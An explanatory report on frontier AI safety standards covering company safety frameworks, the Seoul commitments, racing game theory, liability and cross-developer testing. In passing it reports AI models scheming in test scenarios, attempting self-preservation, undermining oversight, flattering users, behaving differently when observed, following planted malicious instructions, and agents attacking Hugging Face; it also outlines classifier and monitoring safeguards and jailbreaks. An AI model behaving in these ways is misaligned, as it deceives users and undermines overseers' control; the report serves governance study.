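# Safety standards for frontier AI: what industry norms and government rules could require of developers

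## What a frontier AI safety standard is and why developers would share one

A frontier AI safety standard is a rule shared by several companies about how they test their most capable AI models for danger, how they protect them and when they may release them. The few companies involved are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and some smaller ones. Most of the large ones have written their own rules since 2023. In its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published safety framework, a document that sets out what the company tests for and what it will do about the results.

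In September 2026, the heads of AI companies disagreed openly about whether twelve separate documents are enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and coordinate on common safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of the month, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed him, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already have enough reason to be careful on their own.

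### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were examples, and Meta compared its own new models with them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*. Laws need a more precise definition than "most capable", so they usually use the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can calculate before anyone knows what the model can do.

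A dangerous property is either a capability, which is something a model can do, or a tendency, which is something it is inclined to do. The ability to help a person build a biological weapon is a dangerous capability, and behaving well when observed but differently otherwise is a dangerous tendency.

The weapons example also illustrates the other terms. An evaluation is a structured test, such as the uplift trials Anthropic ran on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see how much it helped novices with biological work. A capability threshold is the level of danger at which a developer must add protection or stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. A safeguard is anything that lowers the risk, such as security that prevents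 theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters). An audit is an independent check that the developer did what it was supposed to do. For a model that crossed the weapons threshold, an outsider might check the access logs to see whether the promised security was running on the day of release. Meta is giving its board of directors the power to approve release criteria and to review each model against them. This resembles an audit, but the board is part of the company, so its review is not independent.

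Thresholds differ between companies, which is one reason to want a common one. OpenAI's framework compares a model's help with what a novice could get from the tools of 2021. Meta's threshold, as METR quotes it, depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model seems able to stay below it if a rival's model could enable the same scenario. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore reach opposite decisions while each follows its own rules.

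### Norms, specifications, promises and laws

People use the word "standard" for norms, technical standards, voluntary commitments and laws, which differ greatly in how strongly they bind developers. A norm is conduct that others in the field expect. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg appealed to one when he called the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice". A company that ignores a norm hurts its reputation and may lose some staff. A technical standard is a written specification of details such as how many attempts a model gets at each task, which tools it may use, and how the tester reports the score. It makes results comparable, but by itself it doesn't require anyone to follow it. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a named company, like those sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit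 in May 2024. A law binds a company whether or not it agrees.

A voluntary safety commitment can become a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, although each developer still chooses the thresholds in its own framework.

### Rules about process and rules about outcomes

The California requirement is a process rule, which requires a developer to carry out a step and show that it has done so. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains another, under which signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. An outcome rule would instead set a limit on the result. For example, it could forbid the release of any model that raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than one in a hundred thousand.

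Such a standard is easy to write, but nobody knows how to enforce it. Car regulators can count crashes, but there is almost no record of AI-assisted catastrophes. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that biological risk has few historical precedents from which to judge its likelihood. Measuring the risk directly is also hard. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a model's failures are hard to predict because testers cannot try every possible input and its inner workings are hard to interpret. A low test score is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have failed to draw it out. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a commitment to evaluations that elicit a model's full capabilities.

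Some companies have nevertheless moved slightly towards defining their thresholds by outcomes. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale", which is an outcome, but gives no number. Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative because, it says, risk assessment is still immature. This caution is sensible, since a regulator who cannot measure a risk is likely to set the limit too high or too low. But it also means that a developer can run every required test, publish every required document, and still release a dangerous model.

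### The collective-action argument

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, gave the usual explanation of why a developer would want to share a rule with its competitors. The explanation rests on three premises.

Safety testing, research and added constraints take time and resources that could have gone into a faster release. Meta, for example, held back its assistant Muse for several months to work on safety and security.

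Rivals gain from the delay. Whoever arrives first can win customers who then find it hard to switch, and can take scarce chips and researchers. This is the weakest premise. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants can copy the leader's research, and that some studies find they often do better. But developers will race if they believe that arriving first is valuable, even if they are wrong. In his August essay, Zuckerberg describes even a two-month advantage as "incredibly valuable".

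An unsafe product can harm people who never bought it. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a brake fault in 2018, the people at risk included pedestrians. A company that does not pay for such harm will spend too little on preventing it.

Together, the premises imply that each developer will do less safety work than it would if it could count on the others to match it. The third premise also distinguishes this case from an ordinary price war. Companies in a price war would be better off if they could agree to stop, but their customers benefit from the competition, and antitrust law exists partly to preserve it. Companies that pollute to keep up with competitors would also be better off if they could agree to stop, but in that case the public is harmed by the competition. A shared safety rule is defensible to the extent that it resembles an agreement to limit pollution. Andrew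 Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, evidently fears that it would be more like an agreement to end a price war, since he said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions.

### Two developers, two games

Suppose developers A and B each choose to be cautious or fast. The payoffs below are invented. Each pair lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

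| A's choice | B's choice | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Cautious | Fast | 0, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Fast | Cautious | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Fast | Fast | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Version one is what game theorists call a Stag Hunt. A's best reply to a cautious rival is caution (4 against 3), and its best reply to a fast rival is speed (2 against 0), so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability *p*, caution earns 4*p* on average and speed earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Caution is better when *p* is above two thirds. Neither developer has to be punished for speed to make caution the better choice. An outside evaluator who can credibly report that B is doing its tests may be enough to raise *p* above two thirds.

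Version two changes only the reward for going fast against a cautious rival, from 3 to 5. Developer A now does better by going fast whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 4 if B is cautious and 2 instead of 0 if B is fast. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2, although both would have got 4 by being cautious. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust can't solve it, because a developer certain that its rival will be cautious still gains by going fast.

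Enforcement can turn the game back into a Stag Hunt, in which information can be enough to bring about joint caution. A fine of 1.5 for going fast cuts the lone defector's payoff to 3.5, below the 4 from joint caution, and leaves each developer with 0.5 when both go fast. A fine above 2 makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. The expected fine must exceed 1 to deter a developer from exploiting a cautious rival, so if auditors catch only half of all breaches, the fine itself must exceed 2.

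Even the friendlier version becomes fragile when there are more developers. Suppose one fast company is enough to spoil caution for everyone, which Forlini calls the weakest-link problem. If a developer has four rivals and trusts each to be cautious with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all four are cautious is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, just short of the two thirds the developer needs.

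It is not settled which version describes the real industry. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on classic games, treats capability races as a Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt, and both descriptions could be right. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is about states rather than companies. It cites other writers who consider the race a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt, because racing makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely.

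A fuller model suggests that the answer depends on how dangerous the technology is to the firms themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms continuously choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster becomes possible, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing). When it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, much as in version one. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but restraint still is. The model counts only the firms' own future profit as a loss, so a disaster that hurt strangers but left the firms in business would give them no reason to slow down. The premise about outsiders therefore makes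 the racing outcome more likely.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its internal progress until it deploys a model can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A standard may therefore need to give developers information about each other's unreleased models as well as their public ones. Repeated interaction helps, because a developer that cheats can expect retaliation in later rounds. This makes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma behave more like a Stag Hunt, though less so if progress is fast enough for one round to decide the outcome.

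There is a little evidence on how people play such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between a safe move worth one step and an unsafe move worth one and a half. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. I would not rely heavily on these findings because they are exploratory, the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed, and the participants were not people running AI companies.

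### Are liability and reputation enough?

Zuckerberg objected on X on 15 September 2026 that the market already rewards caution. He wrote that users will not want agents that disobey them, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). Companies also face liability for the harm their systems cause. Meta delayed Muse without asking anyone else to wait.

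He disputes the payoff of 0 for a lone cautious developer in version one of the game. If that payoff were 3, because customers pay for trust, caution would be the better choice whatever the rival does, and no agreement would be necessary. Muse is decent evidence for his view, since it went to the top of Apple's App Store after the delay. But it is a single case, and a consumer product whose buyers would notice everyday faults.

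However, concern for its reputation pushes a company to prevent only the failures that customers can see and care about. An agent that helps its user attack somebody else is perfectly aligned in the sense used in Zuckerberg's post, and the victim is not the customer. Buyers also cannot inspect a model's safety themselves, and waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor way to find out when the first failure might be irreversible.

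Liability covers harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company can pay. If a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion. It therefore has reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention is worth. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) tests the idea at about $20 billion in damages, roughly what insurers could feasibly cover, and regards literally existential risks as uninsurable. Meta, which plans $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, could probably survive a $20 billion judgment, so the problem applies to smaller developers and to much larger disasters.

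Courts are slow as well. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, recalls telling the US Senate in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more. He also points out that aviation has, and needs, both liability and safety rules. He was answering other opponents of regulation, but the comparison applies to Zuckerberg's argument too. The two also support each other, since a court deciding whether a developer was careless needs some idea of what a careful one would have done.

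The reply does not show that every developer is reckless or that a coordinated slowdown is the right remedy. In his August essay, Zuckerberg favours an industry-wide version of Meta's board review, so even he accepts some shared oversight. The remaining dispute is over how much oversight developers should share and how binding it should be.

### Four questions for any scheme

Whether a scheme changes the developers' choices depends on four things, and most of them already have a place in the arithmetic above.

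- What is required? If the duty is vague, nobody can tell caution from speed, and a developer may break the agreement without noticing.
- Who checks? A company's report on itself does little for a rival's trust, and a fine means little if nobody detects the breach.
- What follows a breach? Embarrassment may suffice in a Stag Hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the penalty has to outweigh the gain from going fast.
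- Who is left out? If four of five developers sign and the fifth does not, the signatories may simply have handed it the payoff of 5.

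## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

The first scheme to cover most of the field came out of the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu.ai.

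Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework that defines when a risk from its models would become intolerable and describes the safeguards that would keep the risk below that point. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not mitigate its risks.

Each company sets its own threshold, so a developer that sets it high enough can keep its commitment without ever changing a release.

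### Who published a framework

By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but METR could find only twelve published frameworks, so at least eight signatories had produced nothing that METR counted. IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai were missing from its list. That is a poor result, because publishing a framework was the easiest part of the promise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one, so the companies that had not were mostly further from the frontier.

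METR also read the twelve frameworks for nine elements and recorded which frameworks contained each one. Sorting its findings by company gives this picture:

| Framework | Elements present | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment; full elicitation of capabilities |
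| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; full elicitation; timing of evaluations |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; security of model weights; conditions for halting development; full elicitation |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment; full elicitation; timing of evaluations |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds; both halting conditions; full elicitation; timing of evaluations |

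The Seoul promise covered both development and deployment. Only the six frameworks in the top row state conditions for halting each, and Cohere's states no conditions for halting either. Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere have no capability thresholds, so their frameworks don't define when the promise would apply.

Even a full score shows only that a company wrote something under each heading. For example, all twelve frameworks have an accountability element, but METR defines that element as an intention to set up oversight. METR's score of nine out of nine for Anthropic is also out of date, because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

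### From a threshold to a release: the case of biological weapons

Of the twelve frameworks, all but Cohere's cover biological weapons, so that risk is a good example for following a framework from start to finish.

A developer begins with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe. Google DeepMind identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. It calls the result a Critical Capability Level. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group must approve each threat model.

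The developer then writes the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. OpenAI's higher threshold, called Critical, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that could carry out the whole production process with laboratory equipment and no human help.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July bases its higher threshold on how much a model could help a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. A model crosses the threshold if it could give the team what it would otherwise get only by recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists, and if the resulting weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19.

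Anthropic compares this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline is fixed, like OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Because models improve in small steps, a developer that instead compared each new model with the best one already available might never find that a release crossed the threshold.

The next step is evaluation. Nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so developers use indirect tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials with novices and also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered questions from LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark.

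Test results rarely determine on their own whether a model passes. OpenAI described one of its systems, deep research, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices before safeguards were applied. When a result is that close, someone at the company has to decide whether the model passes.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated those abilities. Anthropic had also promised a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests should give warning well before a larger model reached the threshold. It admitted that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that no available technique could predict one with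 confidence.

If the model crosses the lower threshold, the safeguards follow. Anthropic's 2024 plan had four layers:

- Access controls decide who gets which version of the model, with exemptions for vetted researchers.
- Classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, check questions and answers as they pass and can block them.
- A slower system scans conversations with a cheap model and sends suspicious ones to a stronger model.
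- A response procedure repairs the safeguards when somebody finds a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting the model that gets round them.

Separate security measures protect the model's weights from theft, since a thief could simply remove the other safeguards.

For the higher threshold, Anthropic's recommendations to the industry go further than its plans for itself. It says developers should make what amounts to a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Making that case would probably require security at about level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale, a level Anthropic associates with defence against well-resourced attackers. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold, applied to a wider range of uses.

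There is some evidence that setting public goals leads a company to do the work. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons classifiers, by January 2027, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

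The last step is deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI's framework forbids deployment of a model at the lower level, called High, until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release if the model was far enough below the threshold, or if it was above the threshold but had the required safeguards and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that it needed no others.

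Under the current version, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. They approve a Risk Report, which describes the danger that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission. Their approval is necessary only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make much of the risk unavoidable.

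### Anthropic's pause pledge and what replaced it

The original policy, from September 2023, was stricter. It set safeguards for each level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The companies later made a similar promise at Seoul.

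Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is the collective-action problem: a developer that paused alone would let the least careful companies set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not arisen yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

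Anthropic replaced the pledge with three things. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It issues a Risk Report every three to six months. It also makes promises that depend on its competitors. It aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty to delay ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

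Conditional promises suit a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if the others do. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. If a company must slow down only when it has "clear evidence" about its rivals' secret models, it will seldom be required to slow down.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions expressly allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. A critic replied in the discussion of that piece that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and had told the critic to hold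 the company to it. Another response, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, raises the question of how far Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on the old promises.

Karnofsky seems right about the text, but the revision reversed the default. Previously, Anthropic had to pause or else rewrite its policy and defend the change in public. Now it may proceed unless it concludes that its rivals are careful or far behind. The old pledge gave more assurance to a competitor deciding whether to be cautious, although less than it appeared to, since Anthropic withdrew it before the situation it feared had occurred.

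Another critic, Nathan Calvin, also complains that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its policy, in a list that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He says the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including a delay to its Mythos model and very strict filtering of biological content.

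### The research threshold, November 2026

Within nine months, the new policy faced a test over its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, provided automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

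Doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling a year's improvement, because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. Fitting two such years into one would bring an 81-fold improvement.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated that Anthropic's own private figures implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations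 leaned towards "not yet".

In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean roughly a 76-fold improvement instead of an 81-fold one. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. METR estimated the recent speed-up at about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With that much uncertainty, a company could defend either answer.

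Anthropic chose the cautious option. Zinner quotes an amendment to the company's share prospectus, filed on 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as acceleration already observed.

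Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for security work, assessments of how its models behave, and logs of all critical AI development, which other AI models search for signs of trouble. It also requires outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and is significantly redacted. The determination might satisfy the first condition for a delay under the leader's promise, but the second still depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals.

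The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei described as a proactive step. The delay is Anthropic's best answer to its critics, since it shows that the company can be careful without a pledge. But nobody could have predicted the delay from reading the policy, and a rival needs to be able to predict what Anthropic will do.

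Outsiders also struggle to check the determination. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR, and METR has to work within limits that Anthropic sets.

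### OpenAI's Critical level

In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the version of its framework that METR compared, a model at the High level needs security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before release. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. This makes sense for cybersecurity, because a model that can break into computer systems may be dangerous to test or use inside the company.

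The designation therefore made the duty apply earlier but did not forbid further development or release. OpenAI had to reduce the risk "sufficiently", which the framework does not quantify.

A model with Astra's hacking ability would trigger OpenAI's strictest safeguards, but it would cross no threshold for hacking as such under Anthropic's current policy. METR listed cyber operations among the threats covered by version 2.2 of that policy, but the table of thresholds in the July 2026 version has no row for them. The table covers known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Meta's framework, as METR described it in December 2025, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so it had no counterpart to the automated research threshold that Anthropic says it has met.

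### Whether the frameworks add up to a standard

Most of the companies follow the same template of naming a few dangers, setting thresholds, running tests and adding safeguards. They differ in which thresholds they set, how they test whether a model has crossed one, and what they do if it has.

The companies can also rewrite their own frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. Some changes tightened the policy, such as the requirement since April 2026 that the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the choice of external reviewers. Others loosened it. After finishing a round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Each change may have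 been sensible, and Anthropic recorded them publicly, but no outsider had to agree to any of them.

One argument for this freedom is that if the companies had fixed their rules jointly in 2023, they might have locked in mistakes such as the sixfold buffer that nobody could measure. GovAI also credits their experiments with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

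But if a developer can lower its own threshold, its rivals have little reason to trust it, and the purpose of a shared rule was to create that trust. Separate frameworks are therefore better understood as drafts of a standard. They would become a standard only if someone other than the developer set the thresholds and judged whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic similarly recommends in its current policy that third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

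## Testing for dangerous capabilities and behaviour across developers

Third parties can't judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough unless they know what its models can do, and the developer usually finds that out first. Suppose Anthropic discovered in testing that its next model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI would want to know, because its own next model might well have the same ability, and so would the governments that would have to deal with an attack. They could find out through an industry exchange, tests that rivals run on each other's models, government institutes, or evaluators who work inside the company.

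### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The industry exchange is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that began work in July 2023 with the support of large developers. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese or European developer.

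All the members signed an agreement on sharing information, which the Forum made public in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws such as jailbreaks, or training data that somebody has tampered with to change a model's behaviour.
- Threats are attempts to get at a model or manipulate it without permission, including clues to who is behind them.
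- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, hacking or autonomous action.

The pathogen discovery would be a capability of concern, so Anthropic could tell the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum about it, but sharing is voluntary. xAI isn't a member and might not be told, although the Forum intends to try sharing with frontier companies outside it.

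The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions that a legitimate researcher and an attacker might both ask. But the update doesn't count the exchanges or describe any case in which one company changed a model because of another's warning. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell what happens, if anything, to a member that keeps a discovery to itself.

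Some of this secrecy is justified, because a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and the Forum has to protect its members' intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law. The lack of a category that expressly covers dangerous tendencies, such as an inclination to deceive overseers, is more serious, though a member might report one under model autonomy. Members usefully learn about flaws that their own models may share, but they don't learn whether a rival is keeping its safety promises, which is what a developer most needs to know in a Stag Hunt.

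Governments rely on a separate, looser arrangement to learn what developers find in testing. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might voluntarily, and perhaps informally, tell an agency about a new capability or the early results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which information goes one way, typically from industry to an authority, within a defined period after an incident. A test finding comes before any incident, so under this scheme a government would learn of it only if the developer chose to share it.

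### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Customers could already use all of these models, but each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

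OpenAI tested whether the Claude models prioritised the right instructions when instructions conflicted, whether they resisted jailbreaks, how often they made up facts, and whether they schemed in artificial scenarios. Anthropic focused on behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse, attempting self-preservation and undermining oversight.

The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model from both companies except o3 showed some sycophancy, or telling users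 what they want to hear.

A rival developer makes a good tester because it has the skill to find faults and no wish to hide them. It might exaggerate them, but it knows the other company is testing its models too and could do the same. The exercise also showed that two competitors can test each other's models without sharing model weights.

The exercise was weaker as a comparison, and both companies warned against treating it as an exact one. Each knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. On the test for invented facts, Claude gave fewer false answers than OpenAI's models but also fewer correct ones, so the ranking depends on which the score counts. The exercise also came too late to serve as a warning, because it covered models already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared.

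### Government institutes

A government institute can test a model before release, and it has no competing product. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023. The American equivalent, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025.

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year it and the British institute jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. G4Media's *Cred că mă testați* describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Britain's institute took part with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. In the pathogen example, an institute might learn of the danger before release, and its staff might be able to check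 it against classified knowledge of weapons, which no company holds. But the agreements are voluntary, and they don't allow an institute to stop a release.

An institute can also run the same test on several companies' models. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

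CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek because anyone can download and run the company's open-weight models. The gap in refusals is too large to be explained by small differences in method. It shows that DeepSeek's models refused less, not that they were more capable of causing harm, and a business that builds on them can add its own filters. CAISI was acting on a White House plan that had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, so it had a political reason to make this comparison before others.

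### Evaluators inside the company

The institutes' tests mostly come near the end of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. A misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) could do damage during internal deployment, long before outsiders see it. Safety also depends heavily on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which testing the model alone cannot show. Apollo's example is the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where the problem arose well before there was a final version to test.

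In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

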